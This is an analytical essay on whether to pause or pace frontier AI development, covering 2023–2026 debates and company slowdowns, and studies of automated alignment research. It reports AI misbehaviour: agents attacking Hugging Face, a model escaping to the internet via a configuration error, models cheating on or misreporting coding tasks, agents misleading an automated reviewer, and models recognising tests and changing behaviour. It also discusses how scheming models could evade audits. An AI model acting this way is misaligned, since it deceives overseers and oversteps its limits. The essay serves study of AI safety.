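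In March 2026, protesters demanded that each AI company promise to stop if all the others did. Alexander called this a reasonable request in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), though he thought it very unlikely to happen. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already informally agreed to something like it, while Anthropic had expressed interest but had not committed. A company gives up nothing by promising this until every other company has promised it too. The promise is therefore weak evidence of restraint, but a company that continues only because of its competitors has no good excuse for refusing to make it.

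### Aaronson's test for a coherent reason

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to both the letter and the op-ed in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* in March 2023, while spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He asked the letter's signatories whether their reasons would also have applied to the printing press, radio or the internet, and why they wanted a pause of six months rather than six weeks or six years. He also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether the signatories had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier.

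For Aaronson, then, a coherent reason for stopping had to explain why AI was different from other new technologies and when the stop could end. He thought Yudkowsky's position passed. On that view, AI could become to us as we are to orangutans, six months is much too short but better than nothing, and GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive. Scaling could resume once people understood their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they would do nothing bad. (That last condition is Aaronson's wording. The op-ed contains no such test.)

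Aaronson was more confused by signatories who mocked both GPT and predictions of an AI apocalypse. A colleague who had long doubted such predictions told him why he had signed anyway: academics had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had made them obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences, but the colleague had a good point. If companies replace every model before anyone has finished studying it, safety research will always be about the previous one. That is a reason to slow down even for someone who does not expect extinction.

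Aaronson found Yudkowsky's position consistent but did not share it. He could not fill in the steps between a GPT-5 training run and the death of everyone on Earth, and he could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 saved the world. He saw no reason to think the first story was a thousand times more likely than the second. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's plan would make sense even at 50/50 odds. The commenter is right, but someone who cannot see how GPT-5 would kill everyone has no particular reason to give that outcome a 50% chance either.

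Aaronson said that "one actual major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model" could be enough to change his mind and make him support a pause. He also did not rule out that advanced AI would eventually need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. Waiting for a tragedy makes sense if AI accidents start small and get worse, but not if the first serious one kills everybody, as Yudkowsky feared.

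In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so the attack was much less serious than Aaronson's example, but it helped persuade the head of Anthropic that the industry had to slow down.

### From pausing to pacing

By then, a limited slowdown had a new name, taken from a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase in September and linked to the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack and about AI speeding up the development of its own successors.

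He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

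Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 is much like the case for the surgical pause. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

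He is probably right that researchers can learn more from the newer models, but wrong to suggest that they had no use for extra time in 2023. Alexander asked a few alignment researchers that year, and they said they were still busy with GPT-4. Aaronson's colleague could not finish his papers before the next model came out.

The leader's margin is also a problem for Amodei, who thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies slowed down enough to gain that extra time, they would probably lose their whole lead. Amodei wants to avoid this by negotiating with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*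 reports that he also wants to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

These two policies may interfere with each other. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei, although Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not protect against a system that is dangerous before its release.

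In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to accept outside testing and audits, as well as embedded evaluators. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that did not meet the safety standards for its level of capability.

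The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Even if training took no time, the wait would allow only four to six rounds of improvement a year. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary wait of 14 days, which by the same arithmetic would allow 26 rounds a year.

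### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Both companies had already interrupted some of their own work. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

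On 18 August OpenAI went further, pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The halt affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Axios reported that month that the pause lasted two weeks for models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post "Path to Astra". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the slowdown as part of strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and security, and not as a response to the Hugging Face attack alone.

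OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they will stay cut off until OpenAI thinks its safeguards are adequate.

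OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume, and told the public on 23 October, three weeks after resuming. The day before, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

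Anthropic's delay is longer and was set before the affected work began. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January 2027. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Mynavi News says Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work has not improved enough by January. Smaller internal research projects continue. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

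Neither company had stopped advancing. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released new models too. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a very substantial sacrifice for one competitor, but as extra time for alignment it is much less than the six months that Yudkowsky considered too short, and the other companies did not stop for it.

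### Whether there is now a plan

Yudkowsky thought the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter was better than nothing but had no plan attached. The 2026 proposals specify what the extra time is for. Anthropic is strengthening the protection of its models against theft and revising its training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, and that six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as employees since mid-October.

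Work such as improving network security is useful, and a company can finish some of it in a few weeks. It would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who wanted a method that would work on the first critical try. Better security might keep today's models contained while they train, but it cannot show what a much more capable model would do.

Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how the company would discover that it was wrong. Zvi also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build AI first would not apply to such a pause, but his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be safe, still would.

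Pacing also requires a way to measure progress. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. If every company published this figure, outsiders could compare how fast their models were improving. But they still wouldn't know what level of perplexity was dangerous, so nobody could use the figure to decide when to begin a surgical pause.

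Amodei's proposal to let authorities block models that fail a safety standard comes closest to the plan that Yudkowsky found missing. It would make a halt depend on evidence instead of a date. Like the licensing rule that Carlsmith favours, it could amount to a shutdown if the standard were strict enough, but a weaker standard might let training continue after a few weeks of repairs. The choice of standard matters far more than whether the result is called a pause. Amodei calls his principles "an early outline".

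## The case against any long halt

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause for two independent reasons. She thought governments would probably never achieve a worldwide pause, and that it would do more harm than good if they did. The second reason matters more here because it would apply even if every country joined and complied.

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that an indefinite pause would probably be harmful, though he was unsure about a brief one. He reasoned that extra time helps safety research less the longer a halt lasts, while some of the harms keep growing. He also doubted that a pause meant to be short would stay short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett expected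 something similar with AI, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, and a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

### Lives and growth forgone

Most obviously, a halt would deprive people of whatever AI would have done for them in the meantime. Soon after the White House briefing, RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* raised the concern that dire warnings would stop a technology "with immense potential for improving our lives". Barnett argued that if AI can replace human labour, many economic models imply that people could become several orders of magnitude richer, and that AI might also speed up cures for disease and ageing. He cited work by the economist Chad Jones suggesting that a surprisingly high risk of extinction could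 be worth accepting to get these benefits sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), although his earlier work had done much to spread the fear of superintelligence. He compared developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary mortality. In his simplest model, launching a superintelligence increases people's life expectancy even if the risk that it kills them is as high as 97%. For example, someone with 40 years to live might get 1,400 if all went well. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would give up.

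That model compares launching a superintelligence with never having one. A temporary halt is a different choice, because the delay could make the eventual launch safer. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress, and under many assumptions the best policy in them is to move quickly to the point where AI could do almost anything, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That policy is closer to a surgical pause than to an unrestricted race, but it is very far from a shutdown lasting decades.

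For people alive now, the value of such a shutdown depends mainly on how likely AI is to cause extinction. Suppose that superintelligence could arrive tomorrow and, if it went well, would prevent nearly every death from then on. During a thirty-year halt, about two billion of today's eight billion people would die. If the halt cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, the expected number of survivors would fall from 7.2 billion to 5.7 billion. But if the risk was 99% and the halt halved it, the expected number would rise from 80 million to about three billion. A halt that halves the risk increases the expected number of survivors only if the risk starts above 40%.

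This calculation favors the objectors, since even a superintelligence would probably not save everyone at once. If it saved only half of the two billion, the break-even risk would be 25%. The calculation also gives no weight to people who are not yet born. If they collectively counted as much as everyone alive today, the break-even risk would fall from the original 40% to about 22%. Scott Alexander's estimate of 20% is close enough to these figures that modest changes in the assumptions could put it on either side of the break-even risk.

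People who give future generations much more weight than that have a strong reason to wait. Two decades ago, Bostrom himself calculated that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. Barnett objected that this result depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that nothing would be lost if other people painlessly replaced those alive today, and that a long delay would not change the values of the civilisation that eventually spread through space. He found it odd to assume that human values would survive millions of years of evolution but be too fragile to pass on to an AI. This is a good objection to delays of that length, but it has little force against a halt of thirty or fifty years.

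Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would use its surgery metaphor to support acceleration in general, even though the calculation left out almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the paper did not claim to take the correct moral view, only one that might be part of it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he called abhorrent. Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, is evidently one existing person who does not want superintelligence soon.

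A halt would also prolong any other dangers that superintelligence could have removed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples. It concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of catastrophe if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. If those other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a fifty-year halt would add nearly five percentage points of risk. That would cancel almost all the benefit of cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, but it would barely matter to someone who started from Yudkowsky's estimate of 99%.

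Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology would recover some of the medical progress lost to a halt, and the treaty he and Soares drafted would allow more of it. The lost economic growth would be much harder to recover, because Barnett's forecast requires AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, which is very close to what the halt is supposed to prevent.

### Policing a halt for decades

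Barnett's main objection was that enforcing the halt would become more intrusive every year. He compared the problem to tax havens. Governments generally agree that they would collect more tax without tax havens, but the havens persist because any one country can profit by becoming one. A country that broke a ban on AI could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Barnett thought that preventing this for long enough would probably take a world government.

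Breaking the ban would also become cheaper. Barnett estimated that it should eventually be possible to train an AI as capable as a human with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He calculated that even if an international ban on making chips raised their price by 1,000%, ten years of hardware progress might bring it back down.

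Better methods would lower the cost faster. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If that continued for ten years, a $1 million training run would cost about $100. A rough estimate from one field is unreliable that far into the future, but even a much slower decline would eventually put the run within reach of small companies and individuals. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is also the ordinary limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. If Barnett is right about what a human-level AI will need, that limit would have to fall a long way.

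Inspectors can look for large clusters of chips, but better methods often come from small experiments and published papers. Barnett argued that governments could stop those only by policing what people normally consider free speech. He quoted a scenario from Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that officials monitor for signs of forbidden work. Barnett concluded that a halt of more than a few decades could plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. He also feared that its effects would persist after it ended, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

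In the comments on her essay, Belrose estimated a 30–40% chance of tyranny if efforts to enforce a global pause worked, and only a 1–2% chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. On those figures, the halt would be far worse than the risk it was meant to reduce. But someone who accepts her estimate of tyranny and considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction should still want the halt if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 40 percentage points, which is possible at Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. The disagreement about policing therefore depends heavily on how optimistic people are about alignment. Barnett would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was.

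Yudkowsky answered the claim about tyranny in 2026. He wrote that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a tyrannical world government could stop every country from getting and using nuclear weapons. They were wrong, he argued, because governments greatly slowed the spread of the weapons without making everyone on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. He added that a ban on spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre would add very little to what nearly everybody is already forbidden to do.

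An example in Barnett's essay helps Yudkowsky's case. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell decided that the way to avoid nuclear annihilation was to threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Barnett used the story to warn against drawing drastic conclusions from seemingly airtight arguments. But Russell's mistake was to think that only a world government could control a dangerous technology, which is close to what Barnett believes about AI.

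The nuclear comparison works best in the early decades of a halt, while dangerous training runs still need thousands of specialised chips. It works less well later, because people might eventually be able to do such runs at home for $100, and nobody expects that of uranium enrichment. But Yudkowsky and Soares need the monitoring to last only until smarter people have solved alignment, so their best reply to Barnett is that the halt can end before the policing becomes unbearable. That depends on how quickly the alignment work goes and how much research governments are willing to ban in the meantime.

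One of Barnett's readers gave another reason to think the danger of tyranny was small. The reader thought people and governments would almost certainly give up the halt before they accepted the kind of surveillance Bostrom described. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies, so nobody should call global totalitarianism extremely unlikely. The reader's prediction still seems more plausible for democracies, but it is little comfort to supporters of a halt, because it means the halt would fail.

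MIRI replies that racing to superintelligence would concentrate power more than a ban would, because a government or company that controlled a superintelligence could have an advantage over everyone else that no chip inspector would have. This reply is strong against someone who fears tyranny and expects alignment to succeed, because the superintelligence they want built would be very useful to a tyrant. It is weaker against someone who expects many competing developers to reach superintelligence at about the same time.

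### What happens when the halt ends

If a halt stops companies from training larger models but does not stop anyone from making better chips, unused capacity builds up. Once the halt is over, the companies can put all of it to work at once. AI researchers call this an overhang. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, which would multiply it by 16 over a ten-year halt and by 256 over twenty years. If methods also kept improving threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues give, the combined gain after ten years would be nearly a millionfold. (A halt would presumably slow both kinds of progress, so this is an upper estimate.)

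Belrose thought sudden jumps in capability accounted for almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment. When progress is gradual, each new system is only a little more capable than the last, so researchers can use older, well-tested systems to help align it. After a large jump they cannot do this, and may have only one chance to get alignment right. She therefore accepted something like Yudkowsky's premise about the first critical try, but thought a pause could create the conditions that make it true.

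A short halt creates only a small overhang, since hardware improves by about 15% in six months at Belrose's rate. But the halt is certain to end, and it adds little research time to offset even a small jump when it does.

An indefinite halt releases no overhang while it lasts, so the danger depends on how it ends. If governments end it because researchers have learned how to align a superintelligence, they can raise the limit on computation in steps, and a faster rise in capabilities would be less dangerous than it would be now. If the halt collapses because a state defects or support runs out, all the accumulated progress becomes available before researchers have solved alignment. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to fear the collapse of Yudkowsky's shutdown.

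Belrose doubted that even a gradual exit would solve the problem, because as governments raised the limit, the computing power legally available for training would still grow faster than it would have without a halt. She also expected the decision to become part of a culture war, with little connection to the state of safety research. David Manheim, who had proposed the regulatory pause, complained in the comments that nobody was advocating a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits. He was right about the proposals, but Belrose was trying to predict what governments would do with them.

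Her detailed scenario also differs from Yudkowsky's proposal. She assumed that the pause would not be international, so illegal laboratories could rent chips abroad and the least cautious researchers could work for foreign companies. She also assumed that it would not restrict research on chips. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban, with the expensive chips that train and run large AIs collected in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. That would make the overhang smaller and easier to control, but it would require more of the policing that Barnett feared.

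Barnett also thought the overhang could make the halt hard to end. Everyone could see the jump coming, so governments might be afraid to lift the halt and might repeatedly extend it instead. Each extension would make the jump larger and the halt harder to lift.

### Whether slower work is more careful

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, attacked the assumption behind nearly every proposal for a slowdown that people will use the extra time well. He complained that supporters never explain why going slower would lead to more care or better decisions. He thought American institutions were becoming less competent, and that Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If the decline continued, a delay of five or ten years would leave the decisions to a worse government.

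Landau-Taylor did not expect superintelligence soon, and thought nobody had good grounds for predicting when it would come. He also believed that institutions go through cycles of decay and renewal, so an arbitrary delay could make superintelligence arrive in a better period as easily as in a worse one. If so, the quality of institutions is no reason to favour or oppose a delay, and any extra progress on alignment would be enough to favour one. His argument counts against a halt only if institutions instead keep declining until superintelligence arrives.

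He also predicted that warnings about AI would lead the American government to develop it for military purposes, as he thought it had done with every powerful new technology of the past century. He thought the warnings had already backfired once. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments helped inspire the founders of OpenAI. This history is good reason to doubt that raising the alarm always slows AI down. It is weaker evidence about what a halt would do if governments imposed one, since a shutdown without exceptions for militaries would forbid the military programme he expected.

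In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader argued that if AI is dangerous, it will probably cause a series of accidents that do damage without wiping out humanity, and that slower development gives people more time to respond to each one and correct their mistakes. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026, which the company used to find and fix security flaws, is a modest example.

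The need to learn from accidents is a better argument for slow development than for a shutdown. If nobody builds stronger systems, there are no new accidents to learn from, and once engineers have dealt with the old ones, more waiting teaches them little. A supporter of a long halt needs some other reason to expect people to be better prepared when it ends.

Landau-Taylor acknowledged that Yudkowsky wants to use the halt to wait for technology that makes people much more intelligent. He called this the only proposal for preventing unaligned superintelligence that would help even if all its premises were true, but he still thought it was a bad plan. Even on a wildly optimistic schedule, he wrote, scientists would need 25 years to develop the technology, and the first enhanced children would need another 25 to grow up and begin their careers. He thought a century or several centuries more likely.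 He also saw no reason why greater intelligence should make people more cautious. This last objection is serious because Yudkowsky and Soares need researchers who recognise when they are not ready, and plenty of very intelligent people already work at AI companies.

Belrose thought that a pause would also slow alignment research, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no more powerful than GPT-4. In terms of the earlier formula, she was claiming that r, the pace of alignment work during the halt, is low. If alignment would otherwise be 20 years late and r is 0.1, the halt must last 200 years, even if nobody makes any progress towards superintelligence during it. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and produced theories that she considered mostly useless or misleading. During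 a halt, researchers could still study existing models, and those of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so they would not be in that position at first. But they eventually would be if the only remaining questions were about systems that nobody was allowed to build.

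## Whether alignment could be ready in time

Belrose expected alignment research to go slowly during a halt. Its speed without a halt matters at least as much, because a decades-long halt is unnecessary if researchers can finish the work before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky had little evidence about that speed in March 2023. There is much more now, partly because AI systems have begun to do alignment research themselves, which he thought was a plan that should make any sensible person panic.

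### Having an AI do the research

Yudkowsky correctly described OpenAI's plan to use AI for alignment research. Three months after the op-ed, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

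OpenAI agreed with the op-ed that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and wrote that it might arrive within the decade. But OpenAI hoped to solve alignment in four years, while Yudkowsky thought it would take thirty or more.

The team published its first paper that December. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023), OpenAI worried that human input might not be enough to supervise a much more capable system. The researchers therefore had a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence.

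By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had left OpenAI, and the company had dissolved the Superalignment team they led. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. If they were right, the team's failure is weak evidence about whether its plan could work, because OpenAI never properly tried it. The shortfall would still support Yudkowsky's complaint that alignment was falling behind, since OpenAI would have under-resourced work it had described as a matter of human survival.

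The plan to automate alignment research remained under discussion after the team was gone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, call it a leading proposal for aligning a superintelligence. They describe a version that uses several generations of AI agents. Researchers start with an agent that they have confirmed is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and copies of this agent then study the next, slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is not scheming either. If the estimate is good enough, the new agent joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

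MIRI objects that an early system may be too weak to solve alignment, and that one strong enough may be too untrustworthy to rely on. Bowkis and colleagues recognise both dangers. They argue that sabotage by a scheming agent would be worse than a failure to find a solution, because people would know about the failure but might mistake sabotaged work for success.

They argue that the plan could fail even with capable agents that are not scheming. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced AI directly, because that would mean putting it in a position to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers have to test for something else, such as honesty in conversation or good behaviour by a weaker model, and then judge what the results imply. People are often bad at such judgements, and an AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes people are least likely to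 notice.

The results may also share errors. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming AI one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if a single blind spot causes all the misses, all three will miss it one time in ten, and the last two tests will add confidence without catching anything the first one missed. Agents with the same training could easily have the same blind spots.

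Current models already give false accounts of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. A mistaken argument that a superintelligence is safe would be much harder to catch than a program that doesn't run.

Bowkis and colleagues do not conclude that the plan is hopeless. They want researchers to find out whether an agent that learns on easily checked tasks will remain reliable on tasks that are harder to check, or whether people can break a hard judgement into parts they can check. They report minimal progress on these questions so far.

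### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic has tried an early stage of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to correct in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong).

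Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, and write it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

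closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and a perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by correcting only one form of deception. The program also disqualified any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

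For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements persisted.

They also paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose their own methods. Each person had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

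The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents also left most of the sycophancy problem unsolved, with the full team closing only 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons.

Another experiment was closer to the plan that Yudkowsky feared. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker AI had done much of the work of aligning a stronger one, but the two were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines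 many benchmarks. The early version had also already received some training on alignment data.

These results weaken the objection that early systems are too weak, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. They provide much less evidence about faults without a benchmark, because the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list this problem among the ways automated alignment could fail.

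Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports as a success. That is encouraging, but the count may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide, as the agents that worry MIRI would.

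### Whether weaker systems can teach engineers enough

Yudkowsky's premise about the first critical try would matter much less if weaker systems failed in the same ways as stronger ones. Belrose expected that they would, as long as progress was gradual. The plan to automate alignment research also depends on this assumption, because each agent must be able to assess the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the dangerous step is different in kind from earlier ones because it is when an AI with the wrong goals becomes able to defeat the people who would correct it. If the AI understands this, it has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. Years of good behaviour by weaker systems would then be poor evidence of what a stronger one would do.

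Bowkis and colleagues agree with part of this. Scientists in most fields correct their errors by trying again, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through a substance called the aether. Alignment researchers may not be able to, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake.

Successful predictions of how new models will fail would be good evidence for the gradual view. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster that uses what researchers know about one generation of models to predict the new or rare failures of the next. If it kept succeeding, even when the next generation was much more capable, researchers would evidently be learning something about stronger systems from weaker ones. The opposing view would gain support if a serious failure appeared in a new model without warning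 signs in earlier ones, or if safety methods stopped working once models could identify how people were testing them.

There are already signs of the latter problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company thinks the models may do this more consistently than researchers realise, and may understand more about how people monitor them.

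A good test result can be almost worthless if a misaligned model would recognise the test. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model would pass an audit 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise your confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to 95%. But if a misaligned model would recognise the audit and pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise it only to 52%.

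A supporter of the gradual view can reply that weaker systems are supposed to provide this kind of warning. Researchers noticed the ability to recognise tests in models that could not do much harm with it, and they are working on more realistic tests. The reply is fair only if the tests improve faster than the models' ability to recognise them.

### Better behaviour and a worse rating

In Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, a safety document Anthropic released with the model on 24 July 2026, reports that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties. It also notes that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model,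 as very low.

The rating got worse on 1 September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 changed it from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best results of any model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. The new model was also much less likely than other recent ones to exceed the limits it had been given or do things that were hard to reverse.

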